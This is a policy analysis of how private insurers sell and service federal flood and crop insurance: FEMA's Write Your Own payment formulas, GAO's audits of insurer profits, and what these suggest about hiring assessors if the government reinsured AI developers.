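# Private Insurers as Servicing Agents in US Federal Insurance Programs, and What They Suggest for Insuring AI Developers

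## How private insurers came to run federal flood and crop insurance

The United States government backs two large insurance programs that private companies sell and run for it. The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manages, covers homes and businesses against flood. Federal crop insurance, under the Department of Agriculture, covers farmers against poor harvests and falling prices. In both programs, customers deal mostly with a private insurer, which sells the policy through an agent and sends an adjuster to inspect the damage. The government bears all of the losses in the flood program and most of them in the crop program. An insurer in this position is a servicing agent, a company that earns money by selling policies, keeping records and handling claims for a program whose losses fall mainly on someone else.

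If the federal government reinsured artificial intelligence (AI) developers, as some have proposed, it might also hire private insurers as servicing agents, because someone would have to judge how risky each developer is before public money backed it. The government has more than forty years of experience with such agents in flood and crop insurance.

### What an insurer does

An insurer collects a modest, certain payment from each customer, the premium, and in exchange promises to cover a large loss that may never happen. It underwrites each applicant, which means assessing the risk and deciding whether to take it, at what price and on what conditions. It also collects premiums and keeps records. When a customer reports a loss, an adjuster inspects the damage, checks what the policy covers and values the claim. Because claims exceed premiums in some years, the insurer also holds capital,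 its own money beyond the premiums. It has an underwriting loss in those years and an underwriting gain when premiums exceed claims. Its loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so $120 of claims on $100 of premiums is a loss ratio of 120 percent.

An insurer that sells policies, handles the paperwork, adjusts claims and holds the capital loses its own money when it charges too little for a bad risk or approves an inflated claim. But a company can do the other work while someone else holds the capital. Flood insurers sign a standard contract with FEMA each year, called the Arrangement. The current version, FEMA's *WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement* (2026), makes them "fiscal agents of the Federal Government". They keep federal money in separate bank accounts, deduct their expenses and send whatever they do not need for current spending to the Treasury. Their claim payments bind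 FEMA.

Ordinary insurers also pass on losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance that covers part of an insurer's own losses. FEMA bought $1.042 billion of reinsurance in 2017 and could claim the full amount when Hurricane Harvey produced more than $9 billion in flood claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). An insurer's retained share is the part of the losses that it pays from its own capital. For example, an insurer that passes on 80 percent of a policy's losses pays $2 million of a $10 million fire loss.

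Moving a loss to someone else creates two problems. The first is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to prevent or check losses when someone else pays for them. For example, an adjuster whose employer has no stake in the total has little reason to dispute a padded repair bill. The second is adverse selection, the use of private information to pass the worse risks to another party. A private flood insurer with a good model of a river can take the houses that the NFIP overcharges and leave it the ones that it undercharges. In May 2026, a council reviewing FEMA's future recommended moving some federal flood policies to private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) warned that the companies might "cherry-pick" the safer properties. The NFIP would keep the rest, because it cannot refuse a house for being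 too risky.

### Flood: the insurers leave and come back

Private insurers could not sell flood cover profitably at a price people could afford. According to Pasterick (1998), in *The National Flood Insurance Program*, this was because floods are catastrophic and insurers had no way to set rates that matched each property's risk. Congress authorized an experimental program in 1956, but it never went into operation, largely because the industry did not support it. Hurricane Betsy in 1965 led to a study by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which Congress used as the basis for the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968. The government took on the expensive job of mapping flood risk, and communities had to regulate building on their floodplains before residents could buy cover.

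The insurers joined the flood program as a pool, the National Flood Insurers Association, which had 125 member companies by Pasterick's count. The pool underwrote policies and sold them through ordinary insurance agents. The government made payments to offset the losses on older houses in dangerous places, whose owners paid less than the full price. Heritage Foundation's *National Flood Insurance* (1977), an account sympathetic to the industry, put the members' risk capital at $48 million. Federal money covered 86 percent of costs and losses in the first year of operation.

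Sales were slow. When Tropical Storm Agnes struck in June 1972, fewer than 200,000 policies were in force nationwide, 29 of them in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, one of the worst-hit communities. Congress responded in 1973 by making flood insurance a condition of federally related mortgages in high-risk areas, and by late 1977 the pool had more than 1.2 million policyholders.

By then the partnership between HUD and the insurers' pool was close to its end. HUD wanted the final say on contract changes and line-by-line approval of the pool's spending, and the insurers replied that they could not manage the program on those terms. Heritage called the partnership an unqualified success that HUD was throwing away. But in PropertyCasualty360's *Clash over NFIP is longstanding* (2007), the official who had run the flood program in the 1970s said the pool had refused to pay claims that HUD's general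 counsel ruled were covered. Residents had evacuated because engineers expected a dam to fail, and although it held, they claimed the cost of renting trucks to move their belongings. The pool's members did not dispute the ruling, but their own homeowners' policies had similar wording and they did not want to set a precedent. The official also complained that the pool gave out servicing work without competitive bids, mostly to companies on its own governing committee, and that the contractor who replaced it charged about half as much.

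Both sources had taken sides. Heritage was writing during the conflict, and the official was defending his own decision thirty years later. Pasterick's summary, which describes problems of financial control and a dispute over authority, is consistent with either account. If the evacuation story is accurate, it casts doubt on the idea that having capital at risk is enough to align an insurer with the program, because the pool's members had money in flood insurance and still let the interests of another line of business decide a flood claim.

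HUD replaced the pool with Electronic Data Systems, which was not an insurer and took no financial risk. For the next few years the program was wholly federal, with private agents and adjusters working for it directly. FEMA took over the program in 1979 and brought the insurers back in 1983 through the Write Your Own (WYO) program. A WYO company issues federal flood policies under its own name and keeps an allowance for its expenses, while the government pays the claims.

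The government mainly wanted sales reach and experienced claims staff. FEMA's *The Write Your Own (WYO) Program* lists the aims as selling more policies over a wider area, improving service through the industry's knowledge, and giving the industry direct experience of flood insurance. The pool had offered some of this on a large scale, through a network that Heritage put at nearly 40,000 agents and 3,000 claims adjusters.

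The companies quickly took over sales. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted over 1 million WYO policies by September 1986, about half the total. By 2008 the share was around 97 percent. There is less evidence that the companies enlarged the market. Pasterick found that the number of policies had grown by only about 3 percent a year since 1980, despite the mortgage rule, and FEMA estimates that about 4 percent of homeowners have flood insurance today.

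GAO's early review also recorded a long-range goal of having WYO companies share the cost of claims. The companies told GAO that premiums would have to rise first. Four decades later, they still bear none of the losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025), which adds that many customers may not realize they are buying their insurance from FEMA.

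### Crops: a public insurer takes on partners

Crop insurance, unlike flood insurance, began without private companies. Congress set up the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation in 1938 as an experiment in response to the Great Depression and the Dust Bowl. For more than forty years, the Department of Agriculture sold and serviced the policies itself and kept every underwriting gain and loss. The program stayed small, limited to major crops in the main growing regions.

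The Federal Crop Insurance Act of 1980 extended federal crop insurance to many more crops and places and brought in private companies to sell policies and settle claims. These approved insurance providers, or crop insurers, also began to share in the gains and losses, unlike the WYO companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Crop Insurance* describes a division of roles that has held since. The companies sell and service the policies, the Corporation reinsures the companies and subsidizes their delivery costs, and the department's Risk Management Agency (RMA) writes the policy terms, sets the premiums and regulates the companies. The Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA), a contract that every crop insurer signs, sets out the split of money and risk.

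By 2015 crop insurance covered 86 percent of eligible acres, a reach that flood insurance has lacked. The companies were not solely responsible for this. Congress changed the program in 1994 and 2000 to draw in more farmers, and the government pays a large part of their premiums. For the 2026 crop year, the government's share was $13.0 billion of $18.8 billion, or 69 percent, as of September 7, according to the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Nationwide Summary* (2026). Farmers pay less than a third of the price, so crop insurance is easier to sell than flood insurance, which homeowners mostly pay for themselves.

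### How large the programs are now

The two programs differ considerably. The flood figures below are from the Congressional Research Service. The crop figures combine the Corporation's running total for 2026, which excludes livestock price policies, with industry counts of policies from RFD News' *Crop Insurance Participation Surges As Risk Management Needs Grow* and of companies from Crop Insurance in America's *Providing $160 billion in protection to America's farmers and ranchers*.

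| | Flood (NFIP) | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 4.55 million (May 2026) | 2.54 million (2025) |
| Insured value | over $1.3 trillion | $166.5 billion (2026, to September 7) |
| Yearly income | about $4.6 billion in premiums, fees and surcharges | $18.8 billion in premiums, including subsidy (2026, to September 7) |
| Private companies | 47 (April 2025) | 12 |
| Who pays the losses | the government | the government and the companies |

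WYO companies sell 87.6 percent of the flood policies. A contractor, the direct servicing agent, handles the rest for FEMA on the same terms and at the same premiums.

As of March 2026, the flood program owed the Treasury $22.525 billion and could borrow another $7.9 billion before reaching its legal limit, even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Interest is about $619 million a year, or about 13 percent of the program's income. Present and future policyholders are responsible for repaying the debt. The WYO companies owe none of it, although they sold most of the policies whose losses led to it.

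The flood program's legal authority is also precarious. Congress has extended it 36 times since 2017, each time for a short period, according to *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (Hemenway, 2026). *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the latest extension expires at the end of December 11, 2026, and that Congress had not passed another as of December 7. During a lapse, FEMA cannot issue new policies, but existing policies stay in force until they expire, and FEMA can pay claims while its funds last. The program lapsed for 43 days during the government shutdown of late 2025 and for two days in February 2026.

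### A fee, a share or the whole loss

Companies that do much the same work can bear very different shares of the cost of claims. If a company's careless decision added $10 million to that cost, the amount it had to pay itself would depend on its share.

At one end of the range, a company earns only a fee, as the WYO companies do now and Electronic Data Systems did before them. The government pays the $10 million, and the company's capital is untouched. FEMA can still cancel a WYO company's Arrangement on 30 days' notice for a material failure to follow its rules, but that threat deters carelessness only if somebody notices it.

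A crop insurer has more at stake, because it shares the losses. With a retained share of 20 percent, the same mistake would cost it $2 million. How much discipline this brings depends on the size of the share and on who chooses which policies the company keeps. The Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiation of the Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) for Federal Crop Insurance* explains that, under the crop contract in force in 2010, companies could place the policies they thought riskiest in a special fund and retain as little as 15 to 25 percent of that business, depending on the state. An insurer with that choice has good reason to study risk closely, partly so that it can pass the worst risks to the government.

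At the far end, the insurer bears the whole loss. Private companies had 643,467 flood policies on these terms in May 2026. The insurer pays the full $10 million, or pays a reinsurer in advance to cover part of it, so it has the strongest financial reason to assess risk carefully. It can also refuse to issue a policy. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told a Senate committee in May 2025 that prices would have to rise significantly for private insurers to take over the NFIP's risks, and that the shift would take quite a bit of time.

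A federal program to reinsure AI developers would face the same tension. An assessor working for a fee needs no capital to cover a catastrophe, but it also loses no money of its own if it misjudges a developer. An insurer liable for all losses would have a strong reason to assess the developer carefully, but might then refuse to insure it at any price. The program would have to decide how much of the loss the assessor should bear.

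## Which tasks the government hands over and which it keeps

The damage a careless servicing agent can do depends partly on which decisions it makes. Private companies do most of the work in flood and crop insurance, from taking applications to defending lawsuits, but the government makes most of the decisions about risk.

### A flood policy, from application to lawsuit

When a homeowner buys federal flood insurance from the company that already insures her house, the company's duties come from the Arrangement for fiscal year 2027. FEMA planned to start the Arrangement on October 1, 2026, but missed the April 1 deadline to publish the text because funding for its parent department had lapsed. FEMA's May 19 notice, *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP); Assistance to Private Sector Property Insurers* (2026), moved the start to December 1.

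The terms on cancellation, issuing policies and processing claims are the same as in the fiscal 2026 version, apart from dates and minor wording. FEMA made a more substantial change a year earlier, when it began requiring each company to explain how it oversees its vendors.

FEMA requires the company to use an approved policy form and to charge the premium that federal rules produce. Since 2023, FEMA has based premiums on each property's flood risk, a method it calls Risk Rating 2.0. Congress limits annual increases to 18 percent for a primary residence and 25 percent for other policies. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO estimated that it could take until 2037 for 95 percent of policies to reach their full price. The company may therefore have to sell a policy at a price that FEMA itself considers too low, where an ordinary insurer would charge more or decline.

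The company decides whether the house is eligible, but the grounds for refusal are narrow. FEMA can deny coverage only if a state or community has declared that the property violates its floodplain rules. The company has 15 business days to process the application, or 10 to request missing information or payment. It can stop selling policies in a whole community if it tells FEMA within 30 days of deciding to.

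Under the Arrangement, a company may use vendors to calculate premiums, issue policies, collect money and handle claims, but it is responsible for making sure they follow the rules. A company that also sells its own flood policies may not use the program's non-public data for that business. Without this rule, it could use federal records to pick out lower-risk customers for its own policies.

When the house floods, the company has more room for judgment. Its adjuster works out what the water damaged and what the repairs should cost. An independent adjuster must hold a FEMA registration number or belong to a FEMA program that supplies extra adjusters. The adjuster follows FEMA's claims manual, and FEMA can reinspect the damage. Companies must average no more than 45 calendar days from the owner's first report to the end of their review of the file. They then have seven business days to process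 the payment.

The company pays claims from the federal account it keeps. If premiums in the account run out, the company can draw on the National Flood Insurance Fund, daily if necessary. If the fund runs short, FEMA must tell companies to stop paying claims until it has more money, and the companies do not have to use their own.

A homeowner who thinks the company has denied too much can appeal to FEMA. The company must send FEMA the records it asks for and a summary of the dispute, each within ten business days. The company may settle the dispute itself, or FEMA may uphold or overturn the company's decision. If the homeowner sues, FEMA closes the appeal and the company defends the case under FEMA's litigation manual, mostly at federal expense.

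### Replacing a flood insurer

The Arrangement lets FEMA cancel a company's contract on 30 days' notice for reasons including a material failure to follow the rules, fraud, unpaid debts to FEMA and failure to meet the program's entry criteria. FEMA can also decline to renew the contract at the end of the year.

A company can also leave, but FEMA can require it to keep performing some or all of its duties for up to 48 months after the contract ends, while it hands over its policies and settles its accounts. The policies go either to FEMA or, with FEMA's approval, to another WYO company. If FEMA takes them, the departing company has 30 days to deliver a transfer plan, its data, its policy and claim files, and the federal money it holds. It also returns the unearned part of its expense allowance and pays for the transfer.

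The same process protects customers if a company fails. When a state regulator puts a WYO company into receivership, FEMA takes over its flood policies and whatever it owes policyholders under them, unless FEMA approves another company to do so. Because a WYO company's capital does not back its flood policies, those customers have much less to lose than an ordinary insurer's customers would, and the company is easier to replace. FEMA could probably manage the loss of one company this way, but replacing many at once would be much harder because WYO companies sell nearly nine-tenths of the program's policies.

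### A crop policy, from application to dispute

When a farmer in Iowa insures a corn crop, a government official sets the premium rates, the coverage levels, the guaranteed production and the prices used to calculate a claim, according to the federal regulation as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. The farmer chooses from these options at an agent's office. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (2026), the current contract with the companies, took effect on July 1 and bars them from offering rebates or adding their own fees, with narrow exceptions. Two companies selling the same cover to the same farmer must therefore charge the same price, so they compete on service and through their agents.

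Companies also have little freedom to refuse a farmer's application. A company that sells crop insurance in Iowa must offer every plan for every crop with government-published rates there, except some privately developed plans. It must accept any farmer who has a financial stake in the crop and a US Social Security or employer identification number, unless the government has ruled the farmer ineligible. It cannot cancel the policy without the Corporation's permission while the farmer remains eligible and the company still sells in the state. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies must offer every plan so that they cannot choose only the most profitable policies. A company can still avoid the risks in a state by not selling there.

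The company collects the farmer's part of the premium, and the government pays the rest. The company must also check the farmer's yield history, because a farmer who overstates past harvests gets a higher guarantee than the farm's actual yields justify. The contract requires the company to verify the figures through independent documents or a third party, so asking the farmer whether they are true is not enough.

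If the harvest fails, an adjuster checks whether the farmer planted the crop, followed good farming practices and reported accurate yields, using records for the last three years. Adjusters must have a state license or pass an approved test. It is a breach of contract if the agent who sold the policy helps adjust the loss, presumably because the agent wants to keep the customer.

Here too, the first payment can come from federal money. A company can set up an escrow account in the Corporation's name, and the Corporation funds it when the company submits a claim. The company then has three business days to pay the farmer. Or it can pay the farmer first and recover the money through a monthly settlement. The company's share of the loss is deducted when it settles accounts with the Corporation.

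A dispute over the claim can go to mediation, arbitration or court. Under the contract, the resulting awards and judgments are part of the loss that the company and the government share. But if the company overpays by mistake, it has to return the excess to the Corporation.

Because crop insurers owe part of the losses, their finances matter more than those of WYO companies. Each crop insurer must show that it could meet its obligations in several bad scenarios, including heavy losses across the country. The Risk Management Agency's *Reinsurance Agreements* says that an insurer must be in good financial standing before the agency will consider it.

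The table sets out who is responsible at each step.

| Step | Flood | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Policy wording | FEMA | RMA |
| Price | FEMA, with limits on increases from Congress | the Corporation, through RMA |
| Eligibility | the company, under FEMA's rules | the company, under federal rules |
| Right to refuse a risky applicant | no | no |
| Collecting premiums | the company | the company, for the farmer's part |
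| Inspecting damage and valuing the claim | the company's adjuster, under FEMA's manual | the company's adjuster, under federal procedures |
| Money for claims | federal | federal and company |
| Disputes | appeal to FEMA, or a lawsuit against the company | mediation, arbitration or a lawsuit |

### Underwriting by the manual

The flood and crop companies do almost no underwriting in the ordinary sense. The current crop contract defines underwriting as the company's determination that a policy meets all the terms of eligibility and coverage. The contract in force in 2010 had a broader definition, which the Congressional Research Service gives as determining the terms and conditions on which the company would accept the risk. But companies already had to accept all eligible farmers at federal prices, so the newer definition probably describes the same job more accurately.

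Difficult cases tend to go back to the government. A farm that does not fit the published terms may need a special written agreement, and the Corporation must approve some of these agreements every year. FEMA has to help flood insurers with questions about underwriting and coverage.

The manuals depend on public work that no single insurer would have paid for. Congress appropriates between $100 million and $280 million a year for flood mapping, and policyholders also fund it through a fee. Robert Gordon, the insurance industry's witness before the Senate committee, said the private sector could never replace FEMA's work on maps, building codes and floodplain management.

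Companies still have to apply the manual carefully, because if they accept a wrong elevation for a house or an inflated yield for a farm, the premium will be wrong even though the formula is right. The two programs can therefore provide good evidence on whether hired companies check facts and value damage properly when someone else pays most or all of the bill, but much less on whether those companies can judge a risk for which nobody has written the rules.

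Crop insurers are a partial exception, because they have to judge on which policies to pass more of the risk to the government. But they have years of yield records and a federal rate for comparison.

A company assessing AI developers would have neither at first, so it would have to decide which facts about a developer mattered, how to check them and how much each should affect the price. A WYO company that processes every application within 15 business days has not shown that it could do this. Failures in the existing programs may be more informative than successes. If a company does not check a farmer's fairly simple records, it seems unlikely to examine a developer's safety tests closely for the same kind of fee.

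### Selling without an insurer

If the government writes the rules and pays the claims, it could also sell the policies itself. The law permits but does not require FEMA to hire insurers. It states that FEMA "is authorized" to use their facilities and services, as quoted in a note on the Arrangement by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

FEMA already has its own channel, NFIP Direct. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Direct Servicing Agent (NFIP Direct) System* (2017) describes how it worked then. The customer went to an insurance agent, who sent the application and payment to NFIP Direct. Software checked the address, and a contractor's underwriter reviewed the application when necessary, asking for documents such as an elevation certificate. FEMA then approved the policy. After a flood, NFIP Direct assigned an adjuster, its claims staff reviewed the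 result, and FEMA mailed the check.

NFIP Direct and the WYO companies use the same flood insurance manual. *NFIP Program Changes and Updated Guidance Effective December 1, 2026* (Asche, 2026) gave the latest changes to the WYO companies and the direct servicing agent in one memorandum.

However, the two channels handle different mixes of houses. A WYO company must transfer a policy to NFIP Direct when the property has flooded often or expensively enough to meet FEMA's definition of severe repetitive loss. The Department of Homeland Security notes that these policies take more work to maintain. NFIP Direct also issues group policies to disaster victims who receive federal aid. A simple comparison of costs or claims would therefore make NFIP Direct look worse than it is.

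Customers of either channel had to go through an insurance agent until October 20, 2026, when FEMA began selling policies on its own website, Floodsmart.gov. Buyers enter details such as the address, foundation type and location of heating and cooling equipment, according to Insurance Journal's *FEMA Launches Online Purchasing for Flood Insurance Policies* (2026). They can then pay online or take the quote to an agent.

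FEMA's announcement, which appears in San Bernardino American News' *Easily Prepare for Floods* (2026), does not say who issues the online policies, but it contrasts buying online with buying through a "local or national carrier". NFIP Direct is the program's only issuer besides the WYO companies, so the online policies are almost certainly NFIP Direct policies, serviced by FEMA's contractor. If so, a homeowner can now buy federal flood insurance without a private insurer or an agent.

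This weakens the argument for hiring insurers because they bring customers. The program had 5.5 million policies in 2010 and has about 4.5 million now, and Insurance Journal reports that GAO found 86 percent of at-risk properties had no NFIP cover as of April 2026. The companies don't deserve all the blame, because private flood policies replaced some of the lost business and about two-thirds of premiums rose in the first year of Risk Rating 2.0. FEMA still wants the agents. In a fact sheet about the quoting tool that came before online sales, FEMA (2025) called them "critical to the delivery of flood insurance" and said the tool would not replace the existing sales model. Online sales began less than two months ago, so it is too early to tell how many people will buy without an agent's advice.

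The argument from claims handling seems stronger. A big hurricane produces tens of thousands of claims within days, and an insurer that also covers wind and fire damage already has staff and systems for such events. The Arrangement requires each company to plan for these surges with mobile claims centers and enough adjusters. NFIP Direct can also hire independent adjusters, but it might struggle to manage the whole country's flood claims after a storm like Harvey because it normally handles only about an eighth of the policies.

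Even a small direct channel is useful to FEMA, which can move a departing company's policies there and use the channel as a standard for judging the other companies. The Arrangement allows FEMA to send each company a yearly summary comparing its performance with that of the direct servicing agent and of all WYO companies combined.

The crop program stopped regular direct sales after 1980, but the government can still end up holding policies. If the Corporation lets a company sell policies while reviewing its annual plan and then rejects the plan, the Corporation takes over the policies sold in the meantime. It would have to service them without the everyday practice FEMA gets from NFIP Direct.

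## Paying flood insurers that bear none of the losses

A WYO company makes no underwriting profit in a dry year and takes no underwriting loss when a hurricane costs the flood program billions. Its income from the program is what FEMA pays it by formula, mostly as percentages of premiums and claims. GAO has twice compared those payments with the costs of a sample of companies, and both times the payments were well above the costs.

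### What FEMA pays for

The largest payments come out of the premium before it reaches the government. The company keeps an operating allowance for its marketing, office and administrative costs. In the current Arrangement, FEMA bases this allowance on what insurers spend on five other kinds of property cover: fire, homeowners, farmowners, commercial property, and "allied lines" such as windstorm and hail. For each kind, FEMA adds up general expenses, taxes and non-commission costs of winning customers, and divides the total by premiums. It then averages the five ratios, weighted by premium. For example, if insurers spent 16 percent of homeowners premiums and 12 percent of fire premiums on these expenses, and homeowners premiums were three times as large, the average for those two lines would be 15 percent.

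The company also keeps a commission allowance of 15 percent of premium to pay its insurance agents. FEMA chose that figure in 1983 after consulting the industry and has never changed it. The operating and commission allowances together make up the expense allowance. After the year ends, FEMA can add a growth and retention bonus for companies that meet its marketing goals. The bonuses for all companies together cannot exceed 2 percent of their combined premiums.

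FEMA pays insurers separately for handling claims, in three ways described in its *Revisions to Methodology for Payments to Write Your Own (WYO) Companies* (2019). A claims-processing allowance covers staff, supervision and overhead, at 0.9 percent of premium plus 1.5 percent of claims. A fee schedule covers the adjuster who inspects the house, and the fee rises with the size of the claim. FEMA also reimburses the actual cost of engineers, lawyers and other specialists.

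### A $1,000 premium and a $50,000 claim

The current Arrangement gives the formula for the operating allowance but not the resulting percentage. The example below therefore uses the fiscal 2019 ratio of 15 percent and the claims-processing rates and adjuster fees that FEMA set in 2017. It ignores the deductible.

| Payment | On the premium | On the claim | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating allowance | $150 | none | more premium |
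| Commission allowance | $150 | none | more premium |
| Claims processing | $9 | $750 | more premium, larger claims |
| Adjuster's fee | none | $1,750 | larger claims |
| Total | $309 | $2,500 | |

If the house doesn't flood, the company keeps $309 and the government gets $691. If it floods, the government pays the owner's entire $50,000 loss and gives the company another $2,500, which raises the company's income from the policy to $2,809. About $1,750 of that goes to the adjuster and at least $150 to the agent, leaving at most about $909 for the company's own costs and profit. A bonus could add about $20 if the company received the average amount allowed under the cap.

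Adjusters earn more today, as FEMA raised the fees for smaller claims by about 19 percent for floods from October 2022 onward. A similar increase would put the fee for a $50,000 claim at roughly $2,080. FEMA can also raise fees temporarily to attract enough adjusters after a disaster. In guidance issued after Hurricanes Fiona and Ian, it gave the example of a $215,000 claim with a fee of 3.9 percent, or $8,385. Under the 2017 schedule, the fee would have been $5,590.

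The company can still lose money through its own mistakes. FEMA does not reimburse it for lawsuits over an agent's negligence or for judgments for reckless disregard of its duties. Foley & Lardner notes that FEMA added failure to answer a lawsuit to these exclusions in fiscal 2026. If the company omits a mortgage lender it knew about from a claim payment, it must pay the lender with its own money. But these rules cover only particular failures, and the company loses no money when an adjuster is a little too generous within the rules.

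### Volume, larger claims and accuracy

Most of the insurers' pay depends on how much premium they write. Each additional $1,000 of premium brings an insurer another $309, whether the house is on a hill or beside a river that floods every few years.

Both the company and the adjuster are paid more when a claim is larger. Suppose the adjuster values the damage at $60,000 when the correct figure is $50,000. The government overpays the owner by $10,000, the company's processing payment rises by $150, and the adjuster's fee rises by $290. If the adjuster finds no covered damage, the 2017 fee is only $395. A few hundred dollars would probably not tempt a reputable company to pad a claim, especially as most companies keep none of the adjuster's fee. Still, neither the company nor the adjuster has a financial reason to argue for the lower figure.

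Companies receive no payment for accuracy. A company that spends an extra hour checking a house's elevation pays for that hour itself. It gains about $62 if the check raises the premium from $1,000 to $1,200, and loses about $62 if the check lowers it to $800. Companies that overpaid claims have generally repaid the excess, according to FEMA officials, but only after somebody found the error.

The bonus rewards growth, which companies do not fully control. FEMA first paid bonuses in 1989 and stopped in 1991, because it could not tell whether new policies came from the companies' efforts or from recent floods, the economy and the mortgage rule. It brought them back in 1995 so that companies could make up for a cut in their expense allowance from 32.6 to 30.6 percent of premium. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 67 of 88 companies shared almost $45 million in bonuses, according to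 GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2009). One company said it had earned a bonus without any marketing, because all its new customers came from lenders that require flood insurance. NFIP Direct did not market its policies either, but it grew enough in 2006 to have earned the top bonus if it had been eligible.

In fiscal 2013, FEMA changed the bonus so that a company could earn up to 1 percent of premium for overall growth, and double its bonus by also meeting at least two of three targets, such as selling more policies in underserved areas. This ties the bonus more closely to what FEMA wants, but it still rewards sales.

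### GAO's 2009 audit of six companies

To find out how much of FEMA's payments was profit, GAO examined six companies that together collected 53 percent of WYO premiums and received 59 percent of FEMA's expense payments in fiscal years 2005 to 2007. It subtracted the companies' flood costs for calendar years 2005 to 2007 from what FEMA had paid them. GAO took these costs from the companies' reports to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators collect insurers' accounts, including costs for each line of business. It adjusted the figures after discussions with the companies.

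FEMA paid the insurers $1,982.8 million for work that cost them $1,655.7 million, a difference of $327.1 million, or 16.5 percent of the payments. Claims handling accounted for $155.2 million of this difference, commissions and operating costs for $121.7 million, and bonuses for $50.2 million. The true profit may have been higher, because one company paid more than $30 million to an affiliate in 2007, and some of what was counted as a cost may have been profit for the same corporate group.

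FEMA objected that these years included the heaviest losses in the program's history. At the time, it paid companies 3.3 percent of claims for processing them, whatever the total. In fiscal 2006, mostly because of the 2005 hurricanes, total payments to WYO companies exceeded $1.5 billion, about two-thirds of the premiums they collected. FEMA had already changed the formula by the time of the audit. From 2008 it paid 1.5 percent of claims plus 1 percent of premium, with the premium portion later reduced to 0.9 percent. FEMA calculated that the new formula would have saved $287 million across the whole program in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 and would probably have removed most or all of the six companies' profit on claims.

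This is a fair objection to the claims figure, but the profit on commissions and operating costs was 11.6 percent in 2005, 9.9 percent in 2006 and 10.9 percent in 2007. That profit barely changed in the worst years the program had seen, so the hurricanes cannot explain it.

FEMA also argued that the six companies had unusually low costs, and that the audit therefore understated costs across the program. That may be true of the program as a whole, but the six received well over half of the money.

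### GAO's 2016 audit of ten companies

GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2016) repeated the calculation for ten companies that received 74 percent of FEMA's payments to WYO companies in 2014, when claims were low, at $572 million. Based on the costs the companies had reported to NAIC, their profit was 24.9 percent of what FEMA paid them.

GAO then found that eight of the ten insurers had left some of their costs out of the figures. One treated adjusters' fees as FEMA's expense. Others omitted overhead, premium taxes, or fees to the vendors that run their flood business. The missing items came to about $52 million in operating costs and $14 million in claims costs. After GAO added these costs and made some smaller corrections, the profit fell to 14.8 percent.

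| 2014, ten companies ($ million) | FEMA paid | Corrected cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions | 332.0 | 403.9 | -71.9 |
| Operating costs, including bonuses | 403.0 | 218.1 | +184.9 |
| Claims handling | 62.4 | 56.7 | +5.7 |
| Other | 0.0 | 0.7 | -0.7 |
| Total | 797.4 | 679.4 | +118.0 |

The companies lost money on commissions but made much more than that on the operating allowance. Some told GAO that they paid agents more than 15 percent because competition for new business and renewals was stiff. Because every company must charge the same price for the same policy, a company cannot attract a homeowner with a discount, but it can offer the homeowner's agent a higher commission. Part of the excess in the operating allowance therefore seems to have gone to agents, and none of it lowered premiums.

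On average, about 18 cents of every premium dollar went to agents, 10 cents to operating costs, 2.5 cents to claims handling and 5 cents to the companies' profit. Individual companies' profits ranged from about 2 percent to 38 percent of the payments they received, partly because some paid their vendors much more than others did. Three companies paid a total of about $80 million to vendors within their own corporate groups, so GAO could not tell how much additional profit the groups made from those payments.

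GAO warned against treating one year's result as a forecast. But the 2014 estimate is close to the 16.5 percent for 2005 to 2007, even though the sample was different, 2014 was a much quieter flood year, and FEMA had replaced the claims formula.

### Why other lines of insurance are a poor guide

FEMA had reasons for using other lines of insurance in 1983, when nobody had good data on the cost of running a federal flood policy. Companies have reported these costs to the NAIC since 1997, at FEMA's request, but FEMA still uses the other lines.

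One problem with using the average is that ordinary insurers do work that a WYO company does not. A homeowners insurer writes its own policy terms and employs people to set prices, while FEMA does both for flood insurance. Some companies argued that federal rules made flood insurance more expensive to administer, and in 2001 FEMA responded by adding 1 percent of premium to what it paid companies, about $25 million in fiscal 2007. GAO found that the six companies it examined had been making a profit on operating costs even without the extra money.

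FEMA stopped paying WYO companies the extra percentage point starting in fiscal 2019. IA Magazine's *FEMA Makes Changes to NFIP WYO Program* reported that the companies could also begin selling standalone private flood policies directly.

Another problem is that the allowance is a percentage of premium, while much of the work is the same for a cheap policy as for an expensive one. When Risk Rating 2.0 raises a $1,000 premium by the maximum 18 percent to $1,180, a 30 percent expense allowance grows from $300 to $354, although the company services the same house. Rising wages and office costs would justify some of that increase, but probably not all of it in a single year. A FEMA official similarly explained the cut in the premium-based part of the claims-processing allowance, from 1 to 0.9 percent, by saying that operating costs do not rise in direct proportion to premiums.

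Costs in the other lines can also change for reasons unrelated to flood. If homeowners insurers spend more on advertising to win customers from each other, the flood allowance rises.

The proxy's advantage is that a company cannot increase its allowance by spending more, because its own flood costs are not in the formula. The company keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to run its flood business cheaply. This also gives it a reason to spend less on checking applications and claims carefully.

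### What Congress ordered and where the rule stands

Congress responded to GAO's criticism in the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012. The act gave FEMA until January 2013 to develop a payment method based on actual flood expenses, using data from the companies, NAIC or both. FEMA had until July 2013 to issue a rule under which payments would track those expenses "as closely as practicably possible", in both ordinary and catastrophic years. It also had to explain the rule to Congress.

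FEMA missed both deadlines. It began work on a rule in late 2014 but slowed down as lawsuits over Hurricane Sandy claims took up its staff's time. In July 2019, six years after the rule was due, it published an advance notice, a request for comments issued before an agency proposes a rule.

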